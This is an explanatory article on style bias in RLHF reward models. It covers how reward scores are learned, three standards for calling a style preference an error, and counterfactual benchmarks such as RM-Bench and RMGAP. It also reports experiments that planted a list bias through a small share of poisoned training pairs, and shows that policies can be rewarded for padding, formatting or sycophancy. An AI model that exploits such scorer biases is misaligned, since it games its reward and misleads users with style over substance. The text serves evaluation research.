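# Measuring Style Bias in Reward Models for AI Responses

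## What a reward model scores and why writing style can affect it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which its developers intend as a measure of the response's quality. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these numbers to pick out good responses and to train other models to write them. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then trains on the predictions. RLHF uses a learned score because many requests have no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one poem, but there is no fact to check that preference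 against.

Even when a question has a factual answer, a reward model's scores can vary with the wording of correct responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the scores from a reward model built on the language model Qwen3-32B for three correct responses to the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?": "Rome", "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". "Rome" scored highest. The reward model also produces a running score as a response unfolds, which dropped at the filler words "It is" and rose sharply once "Rome" appeared.

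This order may be right, since a person who asks for a capital usually wants only its name. Someone writing a travel brochure might rank the three responses in reverse. The scores alone don't show which order is right. For any reward model, when two responses to a prompt get different scores, we need to ask how much of the difference comes from content and how much from style, and whether the prompt or the quality of the responses justifies the part that comes from style.

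Style here means the manner of a response (its length, formatting, tone and phrasing) as distinct from its content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt about the health benefits of regular exercise. One response names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a plain sentence, and its counterpart gives the same three benefits as a numbered list. Other counterparts in the paper replace everyday words with medical jargon or pad a short sentence into a long one. Many such features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measures the share of a response's words that repeat the prompt. Other features take judgement to identify, such as verbosity (needless detail or repetition)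 and hedging (cautious or uncertain language). *BiasReducer* (2026) separates a preference for verbosity from a preference for length, and also includes a preference about hedging.

Style and content are not always easy to separate. Lambert imagines a user who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. A blunt response tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warm one first acknowledges the stress and then gives much the same advice. The warmth is style, but it may be what the user needed. A reward model can therefore have good reason to score the two responses differently. Style bias means only a difference in score that style causes and that neither the prompt nor the quality of the response justifies.

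### From choices to scores

Training usually starts from pairs. For each prompt the developer collects two responses, and a person or another language model chooses between them. The standard way to turn these choices into scores goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that item a beats item b is a's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, divide top and bottom by a's strength, and the result is the formula behind most reward models, with x for the prompt and a and b for the two responses:

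P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

The network that computes r is normally a language model with one added layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the actual choice, averaged over all pairs. A pair that the network orders correctly by three points adds about 0.05 to the sum. The same pair ordered wrongly by three points adds about 3.05, so misordered pairs account for most of the adjustment to the network.

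The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt (a prompt offset) therefore changes no prediction, and the training data do not determine the offset. More important for style, the loss depends on which response the annotator chose but not on why. If two annotators pick the same response, one for its accuracy and the other for its tidy bullet points, their choices change the network in the same way.

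### Ratings and judges

Regression on ratings is the main alternative to Bradley-Terry training. Annotators grade each response by itself, often from 1 to 5, instead of comparing responses, and the model learns to predict the grade by minimizing squared error. Its scores must match the level of the grades as well as their order. Scoring every response to a prompt too high by the same amount therefore raises the regression loss, but doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry loss.

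Grades and preference choices are not interchangeable. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same responses. Annotators graded helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 1 to 5, then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly, clearly or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie. Among pairs with equal helpfulness grades, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Choices thus capture distinctions that a five-point grade misses, some of which may well be matters of style. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that developers have to choose a format early, because data in one format often does not transfer to the other. However, Wang and colleagues also combined the two methods by starting Bradley-Terry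 training from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness grades.

An LLM judge is a general language model that follows a developer's written instructions to grade or compare responses. It needs no preference training for the task and typically writes a short explanation before its verdict. Under a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, the judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but must not let length influence its verdict. These instructions can conflict because detail usually takes more words. Written criteria can be inspected, but the judge's verdicts may not follow them.

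Some systems have features of both reward models and LLM judges. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique of a response and then use it to score the response. In *GRAM* (2025), a language model predicts which of two responses is better, and a response's score reflects the predicted probability that it beats a reference response. These systems count as reward models because they are trained to give responses numerical scores. The term "scorer" covers both reward models and LLM judges.

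### How style gets into the score

Annotators like some styles more than others. According to Lambert, chatbot responses are long because longer ones can feel more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to someone evaluating them quickly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference data, and that annotators systematically reward sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the preference for length is consistent but modest in the preference data it examines, and that the preference for positive tone is slight. It concludes that no single feature separates chosen from rejected responses.

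Careful data collection does not remove a preference that all the annotators share. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators label most pairs, then discarded pairs on which the annotators' judgements were too far apart and pairs whose average preference was near zero. This filter helps against noise, such as when one annotator prefers bullet points and the others don't care. But if all the annotators prefer bullet points, they agree with each other and the pair stays in the dataset.

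Good responses also tend to share a style, whatever the raters' tastes. A complete answer to a hard question is usually longer than an incomplete one, and an expert is more likely to use technical terms correctly than someone who is bluffing. Such features therefore carry some information about quality, and a reward model that gives them weight will predict raters' choices better than one that ignores them. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats length as a confounder, a feature that gets credit for what people value because it often occurs alongside it. The paper points out that a reward model that relies on length can look nearly perfect on held-out test data, because the test pairs come from the same source and contain the same association. The error appears only on responses where greater length doesn't go with higher quality.

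An imbalance in preference data can become a difference in reward scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which has been used to train many open reward models. When only one response had list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. If a reward model's only information were whether a response contained a list, Bradley-Terry training would fit those choices best by scoring responses with lists log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, higher. The same calculation for jargon, which annotators favored 54.4% of the time, gives a difference of about 0.18 points.

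A real reward model scores the whole text, so the weight it gives to lists depends on what else in the text predicts the annotators' choices. If annotators chose the formatted responses because they were better organised, and the model can detect good organisation directly, formatting itself may add almost nothing to the score. If they chose them for a merit that is hard to detect, such as the correctness of a medical claim, the model can use formatting as a proxy for it. The 65.5% is compatible with either explanation, and also with annotators simply liking lists.

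Language models are another source of style bias, because they now write and label much of the preference data, partly because they cost less than people. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, and a judgement from a strong language model less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than synthetic preference data. Human annotators have different habits that partly cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same habits to every pair it labels. For example, several works that Lambert cites found that LLM judges favour their own responses over those of other models.

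Which model wrote a response can have this effect even when people make all the choices. In the data of Wang and colleagues, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They offer two possible explanations: stronger models wrote more of the second responses, or annotators favour what they read last. If a strong model wrote a disproportionate share of the better responses in a dataset, the openings, headings and phrases it uses often would be more common among the chosen responses, and a reward model could learn to score them higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) studies a dependence of this sort, model-style sensitivity, in which scores go up or down with a response's resemblance to the writing of one particular language model.

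### What people do with the scores

Developers use the scores in three main ways. One is best-of-n selection, in which they generate n responses to one prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged.

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A style that raises scores can therefore become more common in the policy's responses.

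Filtering across prompts means pooling scored responses to many prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones as training data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Selecting the five highest scores overall, instead of the best response to each prompt, keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. This selection compares scores from different prompts, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't require those scores to be comparable.

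### Variance and correlation

Measuring style bias requires two ideas from statistics. The first is variance, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average of the squared distances between each number and the set's average. If four responses to a prompt score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their average is 4, the squared distances are 4, 0, 0 and 4, and the variance is 2. If all four scored 4, the variance would be zero, and best-of-n selection could not use the scores to choose between them.

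Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. If the four responses are 50, 100, 100 and 150 words long, each extra 50 words goes with two extra points, and the correlation between length and score is +1. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score falls just as regularly as length grows, and a correlation near 0 would mean that the two have little or no straight-line relationship.

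Correlation doesn't measure how large the score differences are. Scores of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 for the same four responses would also give a correlation of +1, but their variance would be only 0.005, and a modest gain in quality could easily outweigh the effect of length. Correlation also doesn't show what causes the differences. The 150-word response may score highest because it is long, or because it is the only one of the four that answers the whole question.

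## Deciding when a preference for a style is an error

Suppose a reward model scores a response 0.6 points higher when its numbers appear in a table instead of a paragraph. The difference is style bias only if nothing about the prompt or the quality of the response justifies it, so an auditor has to decide what counts as a justification before measuring anything.

Researchers have used three standards to decide when a preference for a style is an error. The invariance standard requires that a score stay the same when only style changes. The user standard requires that a score weigh style as the intended users do. The context standard allows a score to favour a style only where the prompt calls for it. Giving extra points for padding nobody wants is an error under all three. The standards lead to different judgments when a table makes data readable, a hedge conveys real doubt, or a user asks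 for a casual tone.

### Same content, same score

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) states the invariance standard in causal terms, requiring that a reward depend only on the part of a response that a spurious factor, such as length, does not affect. Checking this directly requires a counterfactual, meaning the same response with only that factor changed. The paper notes that it is very difficult, for example, to turn a response of length 100 into a true counterfactual of length 50, so it relies on a weaker condition, that scores be statistically independent of the factor. This condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

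*DynaCF* (2026) uses approximate counterfactuals. It starts from a preference pair and rewrites the chosen response to neutralise formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases, while preserving the content that matters to the task. The rejected response stays as it was. The method then compares the chosen response's lead before and after the rewrite:

change = |[r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)] − [r(x, rewritten) − r(x, rejected)]|

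The rejected response's score cancels, so the change in the lead is how far the chosen response's score moved. The method also records a flip when the rewritten response scores below the rejected one. A lead that drops from 1.2 to 0.3 changes by 0.9 without a flip, while a smaller drop from 0.5 to −0.2 reverses the preference. Responses with no valid rewrite get a sensitivity of zero, so a zero can mean either that the score is stable or that it couldn't be tested.

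Such tests need a list of the attributes that count as style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides attributes into causal ones, which should affect the score, and spurious ones, which should not. Some attributes are hard to assign to either group.

A paragraph and a table can both report monthly sales for four regions over a year, a total of 48 numbers. Because the two contain the same information, the invariance standard requires the same score for both, even though a reader can find the weakest month much faster in the table. An auditor could move tables to the list of causal attributes, but then a reward model that also gives higher scores to condolence letters with tables would pass.

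The request for a casual tone is simpler. If a user wants inflation explained the way a friend would explain it, giving a formal explanation the same score as a casual one with the same content would be a mistake, because the formal one hasn't done what the user asked.

A hedge is harder to classify because it often changes what a sentence claims. "The bridge opened in 1932" is a different claim from "The bridge probably opened in 1932." *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether hedges help people decide when to accept what an AI system tells them. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where the system was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns, which had no hedges, did not change significantly. When the hedges instead followed the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, none of the differences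 were significant. The value of a hedge seems to depend on whether it appears where there is reason for doubt.

If hedging is more than style, adding a hedge should lower a correct answer's score slightly or not at all, and should raise a wrong answer's score because it warns the reader. An auditor who treated hedging as pure style would instead require the hedged and unhedged versions to score the same, whether the answer was correct or wrong.

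### A formal definition of a spurious feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* is mainly about corrections that replace one bias with another, but it first has to define which features are spurious. A feature φ is a function that turns a prompt x and a response y into a number, such as a word count. The auditor chooses K of them. R(x,y) is the true quality of the response, which the auditor normally can't observe, and μ is the audit distribution, the mix of prompts and responses used for measurement. Feature φᵢ is spurious if, for almost all prompts and responses in the audit,

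E_μ[R(x,y) | x, φ₁, …, φ_K] = E_μ[R(x,y) | x, all φⱼ with j ≠ i]

In words, once we know the prompt and all the other features, learning φᵢ doesn't change the quality we expect. The paper calls a feature structurally relevant if learning it can still change that expectation.

For example, an auditor might have 20 responses to one prompt, ten long and ten short. Complete responses have a quality of 7 and incomplete ones a quality of 3, whatever their length. Eight of the long responses are complete, but only two of the short ones are, so long responses average 6.2 and short ones 3.8. Length is spurious if the auditor's features include completeness, because length then adds nothing to the prediction of quality. Without completeness, length is structurally relevant, because it predicts a difference of 2.4 points. An auditor who lists only features that a program can count will usually leave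 completeness out.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, length is partly informative because it contributes directly to quality through comprehensiveness, but it is also associated with hedging, sycophancy and a habit of writing more when unsure. This makes length hard to classify, since the paper's definition has to put the whole feature in one class. The definition generally treats length as structurally relevant, so neither padding nor useful detail counts as "spurious". The paper accepts this limitation and describes its classification as conservative. An auditor would need stronger evidence, such as interventions or trusted quality labels, to separate the useful part of length from the rest.

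The definition also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. This fails for some pairs, such as length and number of exclamation marks, since a three-word response can't contain many exclamation marks. If the prompt and the other features determine a feature, it automatically counts as spurious, because knowing its value adds no information.

Two further limits matter when choosing a standard. First, R is normally unknown, so anyone who corrects a reward model for length is in effect treating length as spurious, whether or not it is. Second, each feature gets one label for the whole audit. If tables improve responses to data questions but add nothing elsewhere, the equation fails on the data questions, so tables are labeled structurally relevant. We then can't use the label to find responses, such as condolence letters, where a table deserves no extra points.

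### Matching the intended users

The user standard replaces the auditor's list of spurious features with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied it to pairs in which a language model had exaggerated one feature of a response while trying to keep the rest the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then calculated skew and miscalibration. Skew is how often a scorer prefers the exaggerated version, and it should be close to the human rate. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the scorer and the human majority disagree, and it should be zero.

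An auditor using the invariance standard would start by correcting the preference for lists, whereas one using the user standard would start with vagueness and jargon. Scorers preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, a clear failure of invariance. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features, because people mostly preferred the lists too. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

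Both the reward model's overall skew toward a style and its rate of disagreement with the majority on individual pairs are necessary, because two raters who each prefer the flattering version half the time can agree on every pair or on none. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was similar to people's, but they still disagreed with the majority on a substantial share of pairs.

Using users' preferences as the standard also builds in their mistakes. If people reward flattery, a reward model that rewards it to the same degree will pass. Hedging raises the same problem, since someone who doesn't know when a bridge opened may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong. Raters who can check the facts would avoid this, but they may not resemble the intended users.

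Which users the auditor asks also matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a comparison that tested the rule "prefer neutrality over information" on two preference datasets, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Where it applied, the rule matched 58.0% of human choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. The paper also cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses with a shared rubric and agreed only weakly. Interviews traced their differences to incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging their ratings would hide a real disagreement.

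*BiasReducer* tests reward models against existing human votes, which it treats as the right answers. In each pair in its Arena-StyleConflict set, one response is at least 1.3 times longer than the other and has at least as much formatting, but the person preferred the shorter one. Nobody rewrote these responses, so the test avoids the problem of imperfect counterfactuals. However, a reward model that always favoured short responses would get a perfect score, so an auditor also needs pairs in which people chose the longer response.

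Average preferences can hide errors on particular prompts. If users prefer formal explanations on 70% of prompts, a reward model that also prefers them on 70% matches the overall rate, even if it prefers them for many users who asked for a casual tone.

### Fitting the style to the prompt

The context standard is whether a scorer's preference changes when the request does. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. Earlier benchmarks treat one ranking of the responses as right for everyone. They include RM-Bench, which tests whether style keeps a scorer from detecting differences in content.

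Zhou and Li filtered prompts from existing datasets and built 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each instance, they chose four style profiles. Each profile sets formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence at a level from 1 to 5, and any two profiles in an instance differ by at least eight levels in total. Language models from a pool of seven wrote one response per profile. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each. The new prompt describes a situation in which that response would be the best choice, but doesn't name the response's style. Language models paraphrased each new prompt twice, so each instance has 12 prompts and four responses.

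In one instance about armed robbery, a terse, highly formal definition fits a prompt from someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation fits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Neither response is better in general, so a scorer has to use the prompt to choose between them.

The benchmark has three metrics. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the response that suits the prompt outscores one that doesn't. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of prompts for which the suitable response outscores all three others. Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which a scorer puts the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt.

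Each response is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to the other three, so a scorer gains nothing by always preferring one style. A scorer that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would get exactly half the pairwise comparisons right, which is a useful baseline for the results of the 24 scorers tested. Zhou and Li call all of them reward models, but some are general language models given grading instructions, which makes them LLM judges.

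| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-n accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking that ignores the prompt (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four responses | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3-235B, grading each response from 1 to 10 | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
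| DeepSeek-V3.2, grading each response from 1 to 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The best scorers clearly respond to the prompt, but they pick the suitable response only about half the time. The much larger Qwen3-235B only matched the Skywork model on accuracy, and its rankings were far less stable when the wording changed. A scorer can also be highly consistent without being accurate, as the fixed ranking shows. RM-Mistral-7B reached 50.01% pairwise and 25.15% best-of-n accuracy, about what a scorer would get by ignoring the prompt or by guessing.

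The figures for grading from 1 to 10 may also be low because whole-number grades often produce ties, and a tie counts as an error. This probably explains why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had only 30.00% pairwise accuracy when grading this way, well below chance.

Zhou and Li acknowledge that language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and that real users might write and choose differently. Other language models did most of the checking, though the researchers inspected a random 20% of instances. The four responses in an instance can also differ in content. The workshop response on armed robbery works through examples that the legal definition omits, so a scorer might choose it for the examples, regardless of its tone. *RMGAP* therefore tests whether scorers adapt to the whole request, of which style is the largest part.

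### A phrase that is only sometimes needed

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies the context standard to a single phrase, the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Chinese readers, like English ones, often regard it as a sign of machine writing, but it is appropriate when something needs correcting. For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has upgraded the CPU without success. The correction is needless if nobody has mentioned the CPU or the response has already ruled it out.

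The researchers sorted uses of phrasing that rejects X in favor of Y with a decision tree. The first step is to check for defects, such as a false statement or a view that the writer wrongly attributes to someone. A use without defects is substantive if X and Y form a real contrast, the context gives a reason to reject X, and rejecting X adds something new. Otherwise, it is optional.

Five commercial language models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often, relative to length, as a sample of human writing. Of 307 uses by these models, 45.9% were substantive, 52.8% optional and 1.30% defective, so a fact-checker would have passed nearly all of them. In the human sample, 33.3% of uses were optional, but there were only 33 uses in total. The sorting is also uncertain, since two people with linguistics training agreed on the main category in 77 of the 100 cases they labelled.

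The researchers gave five reward models each response in its original form, in a reordered form ("Y, not X") and in a plain form that kept only Y. Where the construction was optional, three of the models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) preferred the original to the reordered form in 68.3% to 76.8% of comparisons that weren't ties. When both versions had identical scores for general quality, these three still preferred the original in 73.1% to 78.3% of untied comparisons. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original, and InternLM2 preferred the reordered form.

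These figures show a preference for a word order, but they don't establish whether the reward models detect needless corrections, because the reordered form still includes the rejection of X. Comparing the original with the plain form is a better test. If a reward model detected needless corrections, its preference for the original over the plain form should be much stronger for substantive uses than for optional ones. Across the five reward models, the difference was 0.0154 standard deviations of the score, with a 95% interval from 0.0004 to 0.0301. The reward models may distinguish the two kinds of use, but the difference is tiny.

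The preferences of two LLM judges also did not vary detectably with whether a use was needed. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original over the plain form, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.632 for substantive uses and 0.630 for uses with no support in the context. GPT-6.1-sol preferred the original less strongly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also produced the labels that the researchers audited, so it could identify needless uses when given the decision tree, but it did not penalize them as a judge.

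One needless use comes from a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title. The commentary says he is champion not because he finally won, but because he gave twenty-odd years for this redemption. Nobody had suggested that the title was only about winning. An LLM judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it to the reordered form because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

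Some readers may share the judge's preference. Peng and colleagues used linguistic criteria to decide whether each use was needed, and did not ask whether needless uses annoy anyone. A preference that fails the context standard here might therefore still pass the user standard.

### Choosing a standard for each use

Invariance to style is an appropriate standard when a score is meant to measure correctness. If a developer uses a scorer to pick the right solution to a maths problem, any effect of style on the score is an error, because a table or a friendly tone doesn't change whether the solution is correct. Invariance tests are also cheap because they need no human raters. Even where invariance is the wrong goal, an auditor can run these tests first to find which styles change the score, then collect human judgements only about those styles.

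The user standard is the natural choice for best-of-n selection in a product with a known audience, because the goal is to give each user the response they would have picked. The auditor should compare the scorer with those users separately for each kind of request, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

The context standard is the right one for reinforcement learning, because the policy learns from the reward model's scores on every kind of prompt in training. If users want lists on three prompts out of four and the reward model favours lists on all four, its average preference looks reasonable, but it still rewards the policy for writing lists when users want prose.

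Filtering across prompts is harder because even a justified preference can distort it. If tables rightly earn extra points on data questions, responses to those questions may displace equally good responses to other prompts. An auditor who applies any of the three standards one prompt at a time would miss this, so a developer who filters across prompts also has to check how scores differ between them.

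## Testing a scorer on the same answer written in different styles

To find out whether style changes a score, an auditor can rewrite an answer in several styles, check that every version makes the same claims, score all the versions with the same prompt, and compare the scores.

Comparing existing responses that happen to differ in style can mislead, though it takes less work than rewriting them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, imagine an auditor who wants to know how strongly a reward model responds to positive sentiment. If the negative responses in the data also have more typos and sloppier formatting, the gap between the average scores for positive and negative responses includes the effect of those flaws, so it can be large even when the reward model ignores sentiment.

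A program can do some of the rewriting, such as deleting the asterisks that mark bold text. This leaves every word in place, so there is little to check. Turning a list into prose or changing the tone usually takes a language model, and the auditor then has to check the result. For code, the auditor can run the same unit tests on every version, and for maths, compare the final answers. For prose, the auditor has to list the claims in the original and check that the rewrite keeps each one and adds none.

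### Removing one feature at a time

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on a wide range of features. They generated responses with seven open language models, selected those containing a given feature, and removed it to make 200 pairs per feature. They then measured how often a scorer gave the version with the feature a higher score, counting a tie as half a win. With 200 pairs, this rate should usually be between 43% and 57% for a scorer unaffected by the feature.

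| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every feature on the list, but the reward models showed no general preference for decoration. FsfairX nearly always preferred bold text and nearly always rejected emojis. OffsetBias, which is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases, had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. A result for one feature is therefore weak evidence about another.

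Zhang and colleagues also checked the test on reward models with a preference they had planted. They deleted every training pair that contained a list, trained a reward model on the rest, and got a win rate of 51.0% for lists. Then they mixed in pairs where the version with a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the win rate rose to 71.5%, and at 1.40% it reached 79.5%. The test therefore detects a known bias and gives a higher win rate when the training data contains more biased pairs.

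A 50% win rate is the right target only if users don't care about the feature. Zhang and colleagues concluded from existing votes that people, like GPT-4, prefer length, bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though less strongly, but don't share its preference for emojis and links. However, the people and GPT-4 had judged different responses to different prompts. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave people and scorers the same rewritten pairs, which is a fairer comparison. Across their five features, scorers disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people chose it about half the time. On these pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices.

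A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the preference. ArmoRM might score bold text 0.01 points higher or two points higher, and the win rate would be 98% in either case. The auditor also needs the average score difference and a baseline for comparison, such as the score difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with scores from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, so best-of-n selection among the three would return the long wrong answer.

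### How RM-Bench crosses style with correctness

RM-Bench measures how often style outweighs correctness in this way. Older benchmarks couldn't measure this because style and correctness often went together in their data. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the preferred answers to maths prompts in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after an "Answer" heading. A scorer that favoured boxed answers would do well on these prompts without checking any maths.

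RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, according to its table of statistics, each with one right and one wrong response. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the right response, then induced it to insert factual errors to produce the wrong one. Human annotators confirmed both. For maths and code, the researchers sampled many GPT-4o responses to each problem and used known answers or unit tests to pick a correct and an incorrect one. For safety, the right response helps with a harmless request that only sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and refuses a dangerous one.

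GPT-4o tends to write detailed responses with Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues used these as the first style. They had GPT-4o strip the Markdown to get a detailed plain version, then summarise the plain version to get a concise one. With three versions of the right response and three of the wrong one, each prompt gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed plain | Wrong, detailed Markdown |
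|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each cell's accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right response outscores the wrong one. Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each the average of the three cells with that label. In the Hard cells, the wrong response has more detail or more formatting than the right one.

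Suppose a reward model gives a right answer 0.3 points more than a wrong one, adds 0.2 for detail, and adds 0.2 more for Markdown. It gets all the Easy and Normal comparisons right. In the Hard cells, a concise right answer beats a detailed wrong answer in plain text by 0.1, and a detailed right answer in plain text beats a detailed wrong answer in Markdown by 0.1. But a concise right answer loses to a detailed wrong answer in Markdown by 0.1, because the two style bonuses add up to 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 for being right.

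All nine comparisons use the same right and wrong answer, so harder questions can't explain a drop from Normal to Hard. If the rewriting preserved content perfectly, a scorer that ignored style would have the same accuracy in all three groups, whatever its ability. Low Hard accuracy can also come from a scorer's inability to tell right from wrong, but that alone would only pull accuracy towards 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored below that level on Hard comparisons, with 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code.

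### From the 2024 results to newer reward models

The abstract of the RM-Bench paper says state-of-the-art models score 46.6% under style interference. This is the Hard accuracy of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy (70.1%) of the nearly 40 scorers tested. The table lists it with more recent results. The figures for INF-ORM and FsfairX come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, and those for the Gemma model come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

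| Scorer | Year of test | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2026 | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% | 40.4 |
| FsfairX | 2026 | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 38.6 |
| FsfairX with a length correction | 2026 | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 |
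| Reward model built on Gemma 2 9B | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |

INF-ORM led RewardBench in December 2025. It was about four to six points more accurate than the Skywork model in every group, but style still moved its accuracy by about 40 points between Easy and Hard, nearly as much as it moved Skywork's. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained the Gemma model on Skywork's preference data in five separate runs, and the gap was even wider.

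Small differences between papers don't mean much. The same model, FsfairX, had a Hard accuracy of 43.3% in the 2024 tests and 49.8% in the 2026 tests, perhaps because the two papers average over the domains differently.

High Hard accuracy isn't a good sign by itself either. SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, which means it favoured the plainer response. The length correction for FsfairX overshot in the same direction, raising Hard accuracy by 30 points and lowering Easy accuracy by 29. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would have missed the change.

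Many papers still lead with overall scores. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% for a generative reward model that first lists the differences between two responses. The model's training examples label length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. GPT-4o scored 72.5% as a judge in the same comparison. The design may well reduce style bias, but the 76.1% score doesn't establish this, since INF-ORM scored 75.0% overall with a gap of 40 points.

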